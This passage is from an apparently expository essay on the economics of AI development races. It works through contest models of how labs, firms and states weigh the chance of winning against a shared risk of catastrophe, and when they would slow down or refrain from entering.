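The best reply is still unique, because the new term only makes effort less attractive. The table shows the equilibrium probability of catastrophe for different sizes of loss.

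| Prize | No further loss | Loss of 100 | Loss equal to the prize | Loss ten times the prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 24% | 17% | 17% | 4% |
| 1,000 | 51% | 47% | 26% | 5% |
| 10,000 | 61% | 61% | 28% | 5% |
| Unlimited | 63% | 63% | 28% | 5% |

As before, a fixed loss matters less as the prize grows, but a loss that grows in proportion to the prize keeps its effect. For a very large prize, the contestants stop when the cumulative hazard reaches 1 / (1 + 2L / V), which is one third if the loss equals the prize and 1/21 if the loss is ten times the prize. The loss would have to be about 49 times the prize to reduce the probability of catastrophe to 1 percent.

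The result depends on whether the loss grows with the prize. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026), a model of two countries competing to build superintelligence, sets the value of winning at 1 and measures the cost of losing control of the AI relative to that, allowing the cost to exceed 1. If this relative cost stays the same while the prize grows, the absolute loss grows too.

This seems wrong for a company that counts only its market value, which the column with a fixed loss describes better. A founder who fears for their own life is different, because a fortune ten times as large is not ten times as good for one person. The value they place on winning may therefore grow much more slowly than the market does, and the loss could remain many times larger than the prize however much money is at stake. The same race might look worth a 60 percent risk to a company and hardly worth a 5 percent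 risk to the people who run it.

This restraint occurs only when a contestant's own effort adds to the danger. Otherwise, a shared loss cancels out of the contestant's decision. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds that private liability can still deter unsafe deployment if lawmakers design it correctly, even when the risk is existential. Liability works because the developer that deploys bears the cost itself.

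A large loss can also leave the contestants badly off even when a catastrophe is unlikely. With a very large prize and a loss ten times as great, each can expect to gain only about 1 percent of the prize, compared with 25 percent in a safe contest. Each spends almost nothing on effort, and its half share of the surviving prize is worth nearly 48 percent of V, but a 4.65 percent chance of losing ten times V lowers its expected payoff by about 46.5 percent of V.

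## How steeply the risk must rise to hold back a large prize

In any contest for a very large prize, a contestant stops adding effort when one percent more would raise its chance of winning by the same percentage as it lowers the survival probability. This rule sets the ceiling on effort in the simple contest. The percentage fall in the survival probability is the survival elasticity. The size of the prize doesn't affect the comparison, so the stopping point depends only on decisiveness, the number of rivals and the survival elasticity.

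When two equal contestants compete under Tullock's simple rule, one percent more effort raises a contestant's chance of winning from 50 percent to about 50.25 percent, a relative increase of half a percent. If decisiveness is r instead of 1, the increase is r/2 percent. Neither contestant holds back until one percent more of its own effort lowers the survival probability by r/2 percent.

This condition depends on how fast the risk rises, not how high it is. If the probability of catastrophe is 90 percent whatever the contestants do, the survival elasticity is zero, and a large enough prize can induce any amount of effort. Suppose instead that the risk is only one in a thousand, but one percent more effort would raise it to six in a thousand. The survival elasticity is then about one half, and two contestants under the simple rule would not increase their effort further, however large the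 prize. Tunnelling companies that know almost exactly where the hill will give way stop just short of that point, but if they have only a vague idea, the risk rises gradually and they keep digging until the danger is substantial.

In the simple contest above, each unit of effort adds the same amount to the hazard. Each contestant makes half of the total effort, so if one of them increases effort by one percent, the cumulative hazard H rises by half a percent and the survival probability falls by H/2 percent. Setting H/2 equal to r/2 gives H = r, so the probability of catastrophe for a very large prize is 1 − exp(−r). That is 39 percent when r is 0.5, 63 percent when r is 1, and 86 percent when r is 2.

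The hazard could also rise faster than effort. If one percent more total effort raises the cumulative hazard H by k percent, the contestants stop adding effort when H equals r/k. The table gives the probability of catastrophe for a very large prize.

| Decisiveness (r) | Hazard rises in step with effort (k = 1) | Twice as fast (k = 2) | Ten times as fast (k = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 39% | 22% | 5% |
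| 1 | 63% | 39% | 10% |
| 2 | 86% | 63% | 18% |
| 4 | 98% | 86% | 33% |

Doubling the decisiveness of the contest, r, cancels the effect of doubling the steepness of the hazard. Even a hazard that rises ten times as fast as effort leaves a 10 percent risk at r = 1, far more than most people would accept if they were choosing for everyone.

In a decisive contest, the danger can leave the contestants better off than a safe prize would. If r is 2 and the prize is a safe 100, two contestants spend 50 each and can expect to gain nothing. With the hazard of 0.01 per unit from the earlier example, each spends about 24 and can expect to gain about 7, despite a 38 percent probability of catastrophe. The danger helps the contestants because it stops them from spending the whole prize on beating each other, but people outside the contest don't share that benefit.

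### Polborn's model of restraint

The same comparison decides the outcome in Polborn's model, where two or more players choose how loosely to restrict a dangerous technology and the loss from a catastrophe exceeds the value of the prize. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger. The choice could be the explosive yield of an atomic bomb or how much an AI system may do on its own.

If any player's looseness reaches a critical level, a catastrophe strikes them all, so the risk depends only on the loosest player. The players don't know the critical level, only the probability that it lies below any given level. If nobody reaches it, they compete for the prize under Tullock's rule. A player's chance of winning is its looseness raised to the power α, divided by the sum of the same quantity for all players, so α measures how decisive differences in looseness are.

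A catastrophe gives every player a payoff of −1, surviving without the prize gives 0, and winning gives π. The number π is therefore the value of winning relative to the loss from a catastrophe. A careful common level of restraint can last only if

α × ((N − 1) / N²) × π / (1 + π/N) ≤ survival elasticity,

where N is the number of players. The survival elasticity here is the percentage fall in the survival probability when the players' common level loosens by one percent. In Polborn's example, loosening by one percent lowers the survival probability from 0.60 to 0.588. That is a fall of 2 percent, so the elasticity is 2.

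The left side is the product of two parts. The first, α × (N − 1) / N, is the percentage by which a player's chance of winning rises when it loosens its restrictions by one percent. The second is the player's expected prize, π/N, as a share of everything it would lose in a catastrophe, 1 + π/N. With two players and π = 1, the expected prize is 0.5, one third of the 1.5 total, so the left side is α/6. At an elasticity of 2, restraint can last as long as α is no more than 12. As the prize grows without limit, the share approaches 1 and the left side approaches α/2, so at the same elasticity restraint can last only if α is no more than 4.

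To turn the condition into a probability, Polborn assumes that the risk rises in a straight line as the players loosen their restrictions. If the probability of catastrophe is q, the survival elasticity is then q / (1 − q). With two players, the safest equilibrium has a risk of

q = 1 / (1 + (4 + 2π) / (απ)).

If the prize is worth a tenth of the loss (π = 0.1) and α is 3, then (4 + 2π) / (απ) = 4.2 / 0.3 = 14, and the risk is 1/15, or about 7 percent.

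| Value of winning relative to the loss (π) | α = 1 | α = 3 | α = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2% | 7% | 42% |
| 1 | 14% | 33% | 83% |
| 10 | 29% | 56% | 93% |
| Unlimited | 33% | 60% | 94% |

When α is 30, a small lead almost decides the contest. A player whose technology is 10 percent looser than its only rival's wins 95 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent at α = 3 and 52 percent at α = 1. At α = 30, two players who think a catastrophe is ten times as bad as winning is good still run a 42 percent risk of catastrophe. Polborn concludes that competitors can be extremely reckless even when they all value victory much less than they fear disaster.

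These figures hold only if the technology can become that dangerous. If the risk reaches only 20 percent when a player drops every restriction, the survival elasticity never rises above 0.25. Two players competing for an unlimited prize then drop every restriction once α exceeds 0.5. If the prize is worth a tenth of the loss, they do so once α exceeds 10.5. For any positive value of winning, nobody holds back at all once the contest is decisive enough. A danger that stops at a moderate level can therefore produce less restraint than one that keeps growing, because the players reach the maximum risk before the extra risk outweighs the better odds of winning.

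### Whose actions create the danger

The danger depends on everyone's total effort in the simple contest and on the least careful player in Polborn's model. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) studies a contest in which only the winner's carelessness matters. Two states race to build a powerful military technology, and investing in safety lowers a state's performance in the race. The winner then uses the technology, and the chance that this goes well equals its investment in safety.

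They found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. When each state knows only its own capability, or neither knows either capability, any risk above zero always rises with decisiveness. When both capabilities are public, they proved only that the risk is higher in an extremely decisive race than in one decided almost by luck. Public information can also raise the risk, because states that learn they are equally capable cut back sharply on safety, though states that learn they are far apart in capability compete less. In one worked example, public information makes the race riskier when decisiveness is high and safer when it is low.

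Emery-Xu and colleagues use the first atomic bomb to illustrate the role of decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so it was unclear how much extra work would improve a country's chances, and physicists in several countries still published important results. By 1942 the British and American governments were far more confident that a bomb was feasible, and the United States greatly increased its spending. The example fits their model but is weak evidence for it, since the United States also entered the war in December 1941.

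Greater decisiveness also increases the danger in the race over time modeled in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. Halving decisiveness lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 49 percent, and doubling it raises the probability to 81 percent. Because these models make different assumptions about whose actions create the danger, their shared result on decisiveness is more convincing than any of their numbers.

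They agree less about the number of contestants. Polborn finds that the risk is highest with two players, provided that no player values winning more than it fears the catastrophe. With more players, one who chooses a slightly looser technology is less likely to beat all the others but would lose just as much in a catastrophe. The result no longer holds if the prize is worth more than the loss. With π = 10 and α = 1, for example, the risk is 29 percent with two players and 35 percent with four. In the simple contest, where everyone's effort adds to the danger, adding a third contestant raises the risk from 63 to 86 percent when the prize is very large.

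His formula also understates the risk when there are many players and the contest is very decisive. It accounts only for tiny steps towards less restraint, but a player can gain from a large step even when a tiny one wouldn't help. With ten players, α = 30 and π = 0.1, the formula gives a risk of 21 percent. If one player then loosened its restrictions by 10 percent, its chance of winning would rise from 10 to 66 percent and the risk only to 23 percent, so this outcome isn't an equilibrium. If players can also take large steps, the safest equilibrium has a risk of about 34 percent. This is still below the 42 percent for two players, for whom large steps don't change the answer.

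### The player who most wants to win

Polborn's players all end up equally restrained, even if they value the prize differently. A player with tighter restrictions than a rival can improve its odds of winning by loosening them to the rival's level. This adds no danger, because the rival's looser restrictions already determine the risk.

The player who values winning most sets this common level. It has the strongest reason to loosen its restrictions further, so a careful outcome lasts only if that player is content with it. Suppose there are two players, α is 1, and both value winning at a tenth of the loss from a catastrophe. The risk in the safest equilibrium is about 2 percent. If one of them comes to value winning at ten times the loss, that risk rises to 29 percent. The other player fears the catastrophe as much as before, but it loosens its restrictions just as far because holding back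 alone would no longer make it any safer.

A founder who fears for their own life might therefore accept only a small risk if they had no rivals, but in this model that fear doesn't change the outcome when a rival cares only about its share price.

Polborn also considers a version in which loosening is a costly investment. Players who value winning much less than the others may then stay behind to save money, but this doesn't lower the probability of catastrophe, which still depends on the leaders. When the prize is very large, the expense is trivial and the original result holds again. The conclusion would be less harsh if every developer's work added to the danger, because a cautious developer could then remove its own contribution.

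### Careful and reckless outcomes

Even when a careful level of restraint satisfies Polborn's condition, other outcomes are possible. Suppose every player has dropped all restrictions. A player that restores some of its own lowers its chance of winning without reducing the danger, so nobody does. Dropping all restrictions is therefore always an equilibrium, however small the prize and however bad the catastrophe. When the risk rises in a straight line, every common level of risk between the safest equilibrium and this one is also an equilibrium. If α is 3, the prize is worth a tenth of the loss, and the technology without restrictions carries a 90 percent risk, two players could settle at any risk from 7 to 90 percent.

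This weakens any claim that self-deterrence works in such a contest. The elasticity condition shows only whether players who are already careful would stay careful, not whether they would become careful, and the 7 percent in the table is the best they can do, not a prediction. Self-deterrence depends on a player's own actions adding to the risk, and in this model they add nothing once a rival is less restrained. The simple contest has only one equilibrium because each contestant's effort adds to the danger whatever its rival does, so each always has some reason to hold back.

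Players may still settle on the best equilibrium, since all of them prefer it to the more reckless ones if they value the prize equally. Polborn takes this argument from the economist Jack Hirshleifer. Safety here depends on the least careful player. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, showed that people come much closer to providing enough of a shared benefit when the smallest contribution determines the total, because nobody can rely on others to make up for their own neglect. He used this to explain why disasters bring out so much unselfish behaviour. Polborn adds that only the best equilibrium survives if the players choose one after another, because the first player can choose the careful level knowing that the others will match it.

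Players can easily settle on the best equilibrium when the prize is modest, but they need much more trust in each other when it is large. Suppose that two players must each choose between the careful level and no restrictions, that α is 1, and that a technology without restrictions carries a 50 percent risk. When the prize is worth a tenth of the loss, a player does better by being careful if it thinks there is at least a 5 percent chance that its rival will be careful too. It gives up very little by being careful alone, because the prize is small compared with the loss from a catastrophe. When the prize is worth ten times the loss, that chance must be at least 52 percent.

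Laboratory evidence on this kind of game is mixed. In *An experimental evaluation of weakest link/best shot models of public goods* (1989), participants who moved in turn behaved much as the theory predicts, while those who moved at the same time made only partial progress towards the ideal. In *Communication, Leadership and Coordination Failure*, Dong, Montero and Possajennikov (2015) studied a game in which each member of a group chooses an effort and the lowest effort determines everyone's benefit. Everyone does best when all choose the highest effort, but participants without a leader fell to the lowest. When one member chose first in view of the others, or suggested a level for everyone, only about 30 to 40 percent of groups avoided that outcome.

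Dong and colleagues made cooperation hard by keeping its benefits low compared with the cost of effort, so their results probably exaggerate how often people fail to cooperate when the danger is a catastrophe. But participants in their game risked only wasted effort, whereas a player who is careful alone in Polborn's contest also gives its rival a better chance of the prize. Dong and colleagues also found that if a single member ignored the leader, the lowest effort became the best choice for everyone else.

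Another weakness of Polborn's argument about choosing in turn is that each player chooses only once. If the first player could change its mind after seeing what the others chose, its careful choice would reassure them only if they believed it would stay careful. This is a problem for applying the argument to AI developers, who can change their restrictions with every new model.

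## Choosing speed over time: when developers slow down by themselves

In the contests so far, each contestant chose its effort or its restrictions once. AI developers choose repeatedly, and they are often choosing how fast to go. Speed affects the danger less directly than effort does. If a company digs a tunnel at half the pace, it removes the same rock, but its workers spend twice as long under the same weak roof. Going slower makes the digging safer only if something reduces the danger in the extra months, for example if the company's engineers learn how to prop up the roof.

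Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, studied states that can deploy a risky technology before they have learned how to reduce its risks. In their model, if two states are only moderately hostile or the one that is behind is not very capable, the one that is behind doesn't use the technology unless it catches up with the leader. Two models from autumn 2026 address a similar question about AI companies. By then, several of those companies' leaders had called for slower development. Both models compare racing (developing as fast as possible) with pacing (deliberately going slower to keep the risk down).

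### What a month of delay is worth

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Li Gan, models AI labs during a takeoff period that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its computing power among capability research, safety research, and serving customers. Gan fixes the safety share at 5 percent, and each lab chooses a constant share for capability research. Computing power doubles every six months whatever a lab does, so a slower lab has more of it when it reaches each level of capability. Halving the capability research share from 50 to 25 percent therefore lengthens the period only from 18 months to 22.

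The hazard has two parts. One builds up with every month that a lab has a model of a given capability, and the other comes from each step to a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. Safety research builds knowledge that reduces both parts at every later stage. In Gan's main scenario, a year of safety research cuts the hazard to 36 percent of what it would otherwise have been.

In that scenario, a pause reduces the risk only if safety research makes progress during it. Without a pause, the cumulative hazard over an 18-month takeoff is 1.39, which means a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. If development stops for a year at the start while safety research continues, the hazard still to come falls to 36 percent of 1.39, or 0.49. The year spent with the existing model adds about 0.02, so the total is 0.51 and the probability of catastrophe is 40 percent. (Gan chose the rate of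 learning to produce this 40 percent, so it is an input to the calculation.) If safety research taught nothing, the hazard still to come would stay at 1.39, the pause would add about 0.03, and the probability of catastrophe would rise to nearly 76 percent.

Gan defines the value of a month as the net reduction in cumulative hazard from one more month of delay. When labs put 50 percent of their computing power into research, an extra month reduces cumulative hazard by 0.108 through better safety knowledge and adds 0.026 through longer exposure. The net reduction, calculated from unrounded figures, is about 0.083, or 8.3 percent. That figure is in units of cumulative hazard, not percentage points of probability. If the labs have a 25 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe, a reduction of 0.083 raises it to about 27 percent.

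### The rule for slowing down

In Gan's model, a lab's expected payoff is the product of three factors: the probability that no catastrophe occurs, a discount for the time until the lab completes the takeoff, and what it can expect to own at that point. The third factor equals the lab's existing value B plus its chance of winning times the prize Π. The lab can therefore compare percentage changes in the three factors.

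Suppose there are N equal labs and one of them speeds up enough to finish a month earlier. This changes its payoff in three ways:

- It receives everything a month sooner. This is worth r, the monthly discount rate, which Gan sets at 0.25 percent.
- Its odds against each rival improve by a factor of e^κ, where κ measures the decisiveness of the contest. With three labs and κ at 0.075, its chance of winning rises from 33.3 to 35.0 percent. If the prize is three times the lab's existing value, what it can expect to own rises by 2.5 percent. The general formula for this gain is κ(N − 1)π / N, where π is the prize's share of everything the labs will own between them, Π / (Π + NB).
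- It raises the hazard, but only the part that comes from its own models, which is one Nth of the total. Its payoff falls by the value of a month divided by N.

(The letters r and π had other meanings in the previous section.) The lab stops speeding up when the loss equals the two gains. Multiplying everything by N gives the rule

value of a month = Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

The last term is the incentive to win the prize. The term Nr comes from impatience, and it includes N because a lab that delays alone makes only its own models safer. If a rule slowed every lab together, they would gain the full value of a month's delay and each lab's chance of winning would stay the same, so the labs would jointly accept a delay whenever the value of a month was above r.

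A growing prize raises this threshold only up to a limit, because π cannot exceed 1. With three labs and κ at 0.075, the threshold is 4.5 percent if the prize equals a lab's existing value, 8.3 percent if it is three times as large and 12 percent if it is nine times as large. It approaches 15.8 percent as the prize grows without limit. As in the static contest, a larger prize gives a contestant more to lose as well as more to win. Decisiveness has no such limit, so the threshold can rise above any given danger if the contest rewards a short lead strongly enough.

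The limit offers little reassurance in this scenario, because the value of a month doesn't rise enough to reach it. When the prize is nine times a lab's existing value, all three labs put 95 percent of their computing power into research, the most they can after setting aside 5 percent for safety.

### Three labs in a calibrated race

The table shows what different cases imply in the main scenario. The second column is the rule's threshold, the smallest reduction in hazard for which a lab would accept a month's delay.

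| Case | Saving needed | Research share | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest half as decisive | 4.5% | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Contest twice as decisive | 15.8% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| No reward for arriving early | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One research share set for all labs | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
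| Two racing labs | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four racing labs | 10.6% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

Self-deterrence is strong when the prize gives labs no reason to arrive early. Even labs that compete, discount the future and ignore most of one another's losses would then cut research to a third of one percent of their computing power. When there is a benefit to arriving early, the same labs, with the same fear of catastrophe, run a 75 percent risk of it.

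These figures describe a scenario and are not predictions. Gan took the 18 months, the 75 percent and the three companies from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that chose the numbers by judgment. He assumed that racing labs devote 50 percent of their computing power to research and chose κ to match. The first row therefore contains the assumptions, and the other rows follow from them. The calibration shows that if labs do race this hard towards a danger this large, impatience and disregard for rivals' losses would not explain it, because together they justify racing only past a threshold of 0.75 percent. It can't show that the contest for AGI is this decisive.

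The conclusions change when Gan fits the model to a lower probability of catastrophe at full speed, 25 percent. The value of a month at a 50 percent research share is then only 1.7 percent, and without any reward for arriving early the labs would still put 5.2 percent of their computing power into research, instead of 0.33 percent. The contest explains 65 percent of the gap in risk between the race and the common rule at the higher danger, but only 44 percent at the lower one, averaged over the two orders in which Gan can remove the contest and the disregard for rivals' losses. That disregard may therefore be the smaller problem only when the danger is very high.

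If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 percent, impatience is enough to explain the race without the contest. At a 10 percent risk, a month of delay saves only 0.63 percent of cumulative hazard, less than the 0.75 percent needed to offset impatience, so labs would put more than half of their computing power into research even if the prize did not depend on arrival dates. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers give median probabilities of 5 to 10 percent. He argues that the probability for a full-speed takeoff should be higher than these general estimates, but a lab that believed the survey figure would have little reason to hold back.

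### When waiting saves nothing

Without safety learning, self-deterrence disappears from Gan's model. A lab has to take every step to a stronger model eventually, and without new knowledge each step is as dangerous next year as it is now, while the hazard of having the current model keeps building up. A month of delay therefore adds to the total hazard, so its value is negative at every research share. Neither racing labs nor labs that agreed on a common rule would slow down, even if the probability of catastrophe were high.

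Slow learning weakens restraint in the same way. If racing labs learned three quarters as much from each month of safety research as in the main scenario, they would raise their research share from 50 to 95 percent, and the probability of catastrophe would be 89 percent. If they learned a quarter more, full speed would carry a 63 percent risk instead of 75, but they would raise their research share to 61 percent and run a 66 percent risk, undoing about a quarter of the improvement. In the simple contest, contestants for a very large prize undid the whole improvement.

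A short takeoff has a similar effect to slow learning. If the whole 75 percent risk falls within 9 months instead of 18, each month at a given level is more dangerous, and hurrying avoids more exposure. The loss from an extra month of exposure rises from 2.6 to 6.4 percent, while the gain from extra knowledge stays near 11 percent. With κ at 0.075, the labs then race with 95 percent of their computing power, compared with 33 percent if full speed would take 36 months. A lab that expects rapid progress therefore has less reason to slow down, even if it thinks the total danger is the same.

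### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment and respond to each other. Each chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing). A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or of society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm's technology is at or below the threshold. Above it, both firms face a hazard that stays the same or rises as that technology gets further above the threshold. A firm that pauses above the threshold remains in danger until the threshold catches up.

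A disaster ends both firms' future profits. The firms don't care about deaths or harm to the public, so any restraint comes from the danger to their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms also counted losses to society. Development costs nothing. A firm's profit grows at the rate α with each unit of capability it adds and shrinks at the rate β with each unit its rival adds. Since α is larger than β, both firms gain when they advance together.

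Suppose first that the hazard above the threshold is a constant λ, and that both firms start level with the threshold. If they race forever, their profits grow at α − β. With a discount rate of r, future profits are worth

1 / (r − (α − β) + λ)

for each unit of current profit. If both match the threshold's speed, their profits grow at only g(α − β) but the hazard is zero, so future profits are worth 1 / (r − g(α − β)). Pacing together is worth more when λ is above (1 − g)(α − β), which is the growth in profit that both give up by slowing down.

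A firm gives up more by slowing down alone than by slowing down together with its rival. If it is slightly ahead of a rival that never stops racing, its profits grow at gα − β while it paces, because the rival is catching up. Pacing would be worth 1 / (r + β − gα) if the lead lasted forever, and the same value determines whether even a short spell of pacing is worthwhile. Pacing is better than racing when λ is above (1 − g)α. This cutoff is (1 − g)β higher than the one for two firms that slow down together, and the difference is the loss a firm suffers when its rival keeps racing.

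As in the static contest, the size of the prize does not affect the comparison, so multiplying both firms' profits by ten changes neither cutoff.

### One case in three regions

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α is 2, β is 1, the discount rate is 3 and g is 0.5, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The table applies their formulas to three constant hazards, with values per unit of current profit.

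| Hazard above the threshold | Both race | Both pace | Leader paces, rival races | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.455 | 0.400 | 0.333 | Only racing |
| 0.8 | 0.357 | 0.400 | 0.333 | Racing or pacing |
| 1.5 | 0.286 | 0.400 | 0.333 | Only pacing |

At a hazard of 0.2, either firm can guarantee itself a payoff of 0.455 by racing, whatever its rival does, so no agreement to pace forever can last. The probability of disaster is 18 percent within one unit of time and 86 percent within ten. The firms accept this risk because they discount the future so heavily that profits ten units away hardly count. Fudenberg and Koh show that firms that discount even more heavily would race at every moment. In this example, their proof rules out only permanent pacing, so the firms might still hold back temporarily.

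At 0.8, both firms do better if both pace than if both race, but each wants to pace only if the other does. If both expect a race, they race, and the probability of disaster within one unit of time is 55 percent, even though a completely safe path would earn them more. Each can sustain pacing by threatening to race forever if the other stops pacing. The threat is credible because racing is the best reply to a rival that races.

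Self-deterrence alone can't produce pacing in this middle region, since a firm also has to trust that its rival will slow down. Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with a hazard that rises with distance and is equivalent to a constant 0.9. A firm with a small lead earns 0.3448 by racing at once, but only 0.3396 if it first paces until its rival catches up and both then race. Pacing first leaves the firm about 1.5 percent worse off because the short period of safety doesn't make up for losing its lead.

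At 1.5, the danger is great enough that a leader slows down even if its rival won't. This is the only region where self-deterrence works without trust. But it applies to a firm that is ahead, because the leader's technology sets the danger for both. A firm level with a racing rival can't make itself safer by slowing down, just as a careful player in Polborn's model can't when its rival has dropped all restrictions. Fudenberg and Koh exclude permanent racing here by requiring each firm's strategy to be its best from every position, including the lead.

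Even in this region, the firms don't pace from every starting point. If they are already above the threshold, they face the hazard while they wait for it to catch up, and beyond a certain distance they do better to race on. By the formulas for a constant hazard, two tied firms race on once they are about 0.05 units of capability above the threshold if the hazard is 0.8, and about 0.11 units if it is 1.5. Racing firms in this example would pass those distances in roughly 0.1 and 0.2 units of time. Self-deterrence can therefore keep firms from crossing the threshold but fail to bring them back once they are far enough above it.

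Firms that respond to each other can also cooperate in taking risks. When profits grow fast enough compared with the discount rate and the hazard, Fudenberg and Koh find an equilibrium in which the firms take turns, one racing while the other waits, and both earn more than they would by staying safe. The example above doesn't meet this condition because its discount rate is too high.

### What moves the boundaries

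Faster safety progress favours pacing. If the threshold rises at nine tenths of top speed instead of half, the cutoffs fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.1 and 0.2, so a hazard of 0.3 that previously led only to racing now leads only to pacing. Firms give up little growth by matching a fast threshold, so a smaller hazard is enough to make them pace. But when the hazard starts at zero and rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances at almost top speed, because a racing firm pulls away from the threshold so slowly that the hazard takes a long time to build up.

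A lower discount rate also favours pacing, but only if the hazard rises with distance. Under a constant hazard, a race is as dangerous at the start as it is later, so the discount rate does not affect either cutoff. When the hazard rises, the worst danger lies in the future, and patient firms give it more weight. Fudenberg and Koh summarise a rising hazard by its effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth the same. In one of their examples, the discount rate is 3, the effective hazard is 0.9, and both racing and pacing are possible. With the same danger, a rate of 2 raises the effective hazard to about 1.1, leaving only pacing, while a rate of 10 lowers it to about 0.33, leaving only racing. A company that needs results this year may therefore race where a more patient one would pace itself.

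Pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their capabilities. Suppose a rival sees a firm's new model only when the firm deploys it, after a fixed lag. A firm that secretly races during the lag builds a lead that its rival can never close, because both then race at the same top speed. In the middle region, pacing can last only if the lag is short enough. With the example's numbers and a constant hazard of 0.8, the longest lag that still permits pacing is about 0.35 units of time. Racing for that long would give a firm a lead that raises its profit about 19 percent above what it would earn if level with its rival. At a hazard of 0.6, the longest lag is only about 0.09 units, because a smaller lead is enough to make cheating worthwhile when the danger is lower.

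Firms can't sustain pacing below the lower cutoff even with short lags, and they can sustain it above the upper cutoff with any lag. Racing together remains a Nash equilibrium at every lag and level of hazard, so visible capabilities make pacing possible in more cases but don't ensure that firms choose it. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator working inside each company could shorten the lag by revealing its progress before deployment.

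Fudenberg and Koh's earlier model, in *Racing to Ruin*, gives some support to the conclusion about visibility. It assumes that a firm that stops can never resume and that the danger ends once both firms have stopped. When each firm learns only after a delay that the other has stopped, they develop the technology further, and the risk of ruin rises.

### Where the two models differ

The models differ on whose technology is dangerous. In Gan's model, every lab's technology adds to the hazard, so even a lab that is behind has some reason to slow down. In Fudenberg and Koh's, only the leader's technology matters, so a firm that is behind races at full speed until it catches up. If a trailing developer's technology could also escape control, Fudenberg and Koh's model understates both the danger from that developer and its reasons to slow down.

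They also differ on whether firms can wait safely. Firms at Fudenberg and Koh's threshold face no hazard, and if the danger above it is great enough, they can stay there even if safety hardly advances, since the cutoffs approach α − β and α as g falls towards zero. Gan's labs are already in danger when the takeoff begins and must cross the whole dangerous stretch, so without safety learning they gain nothing by waiting. His conclusion is close to what Fudenberg and Koh's model implies for firms that start above a threshold that barely moves. Whether self-deterrence requires safety learning therefore depends on whether today's AI systems are already dangerous to keep.

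In Gan's model, each lab chooses its research share once, so it can't respond to a rival's progress, reward a rival's restraint or punish its absence. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can watch each other and respond, which is why they can pace in the middle region. Gan's race might therefore be less reckless if his labs could do the same, but the three labs would first have to prefer a slower race and trust one another to keep to it.

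Gan considers a stronger form of openness, in which every lab publishes all its capability findings at once. No lab could then get ahead, and each lab's research would advance the shared frontier and raise the danger for everyone. The labs would slow down to the pace of the common rule without any threat or enforcement. Gan warns that real releases come late, that labs would keep some research private and that foreign rivals could use what the labs publish. An evaluator who reveals how advanced a lab's models are, but not how it built them, would leave the contest in place and rely on the fear of a race to hold the labs back.

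In both models, safety improves over time at a rate that doesn't depend on how advanced AI is. Gan's equations allow the rate of learning to vary with capability, but he holds it constant in the calibration, and Fudenberg and Koh's threshold rises at the same speed whether the firms race or pause. If researchers can learn how to control powerful systems only by studying them, they would learn much less from a pause at a lower level of capability than either model implies. Developers would then have less reason to slow down early, and the best time to slow down would be when their systems were advanced enough to learn from but not yet too dangerous to study.

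## When a rival would run the risk anyway

Once in the race, a developer can weigh the benefit of a little more effort against the slightly higher risk of catastrophe, and stop adding effort when the risk outweighs the benefit. To decide whether to enter at all, it has to compare a future in which it competes with one in which its rivals go ahead without it. If the rivals would create nearly the same danger anyway, staying out reduces the risk very little.

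### The condition for entering

Let q0 be the background risk, which is the probability of catastrophe if the contestant stays out, and q1 the probability if it enters. The added risk is q1 − q0. Let V be the value of the prize and w the contestant's chance of winning if it enters and no catastrophe happens. In this section, D is the loss in a catastrophe, which earlier sections called L, and L is the value of losing safely, meaning that a rival wins and no catastrophe follows.

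A contestant that stays out can expect

(1 − q0) × L − q0 × D.

One that enters can expect

(1 − q1) × (w × V + (1 − w) × L) − q1 × D.

Subtracting the first from the second and rearranging gives the condition for entry:

(1 − q1) × w × (V − L) > (q1 − q0) × (L + D).

The left side is the gain from having a chance to win. It uses V − L because a loser still receives L, and it shrinks as the risk grows. The right side is the added risk multiplied by what a contestant that stays out would lose in a catastrophe, which is D plus the L it would otherwise have received. The condition ignores the cost of competing, which would add to the right side.

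Suppose the prize is worth 100, losing safely is worth 20, a catastrophe is worth −100, and a contestant who enters has a one-half chance of winning if no catastrophe occurs. If the background risk of catastrophe is 10 percent, staying out is worth 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 8. Entering is worth 60 − 160 × q1, where q1 is the risk of catastrophe if the contestant enters. This equals 8 when q1 is 32.5 percent, so the contestant enters at any risk below that, which is more than three times the background risk. If the prize is worth 10,000 instead, the contestant enters at any risk up to about 98 percent.

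The table gives the highest total risk at which the contestant still enters.

| Prize | No background risk | Background risk of 10% | Background risk of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25% | 32.5% | 62.5% |
| 1,000 | 80% | 82% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 97.7% | 97.9% | 98.8% |

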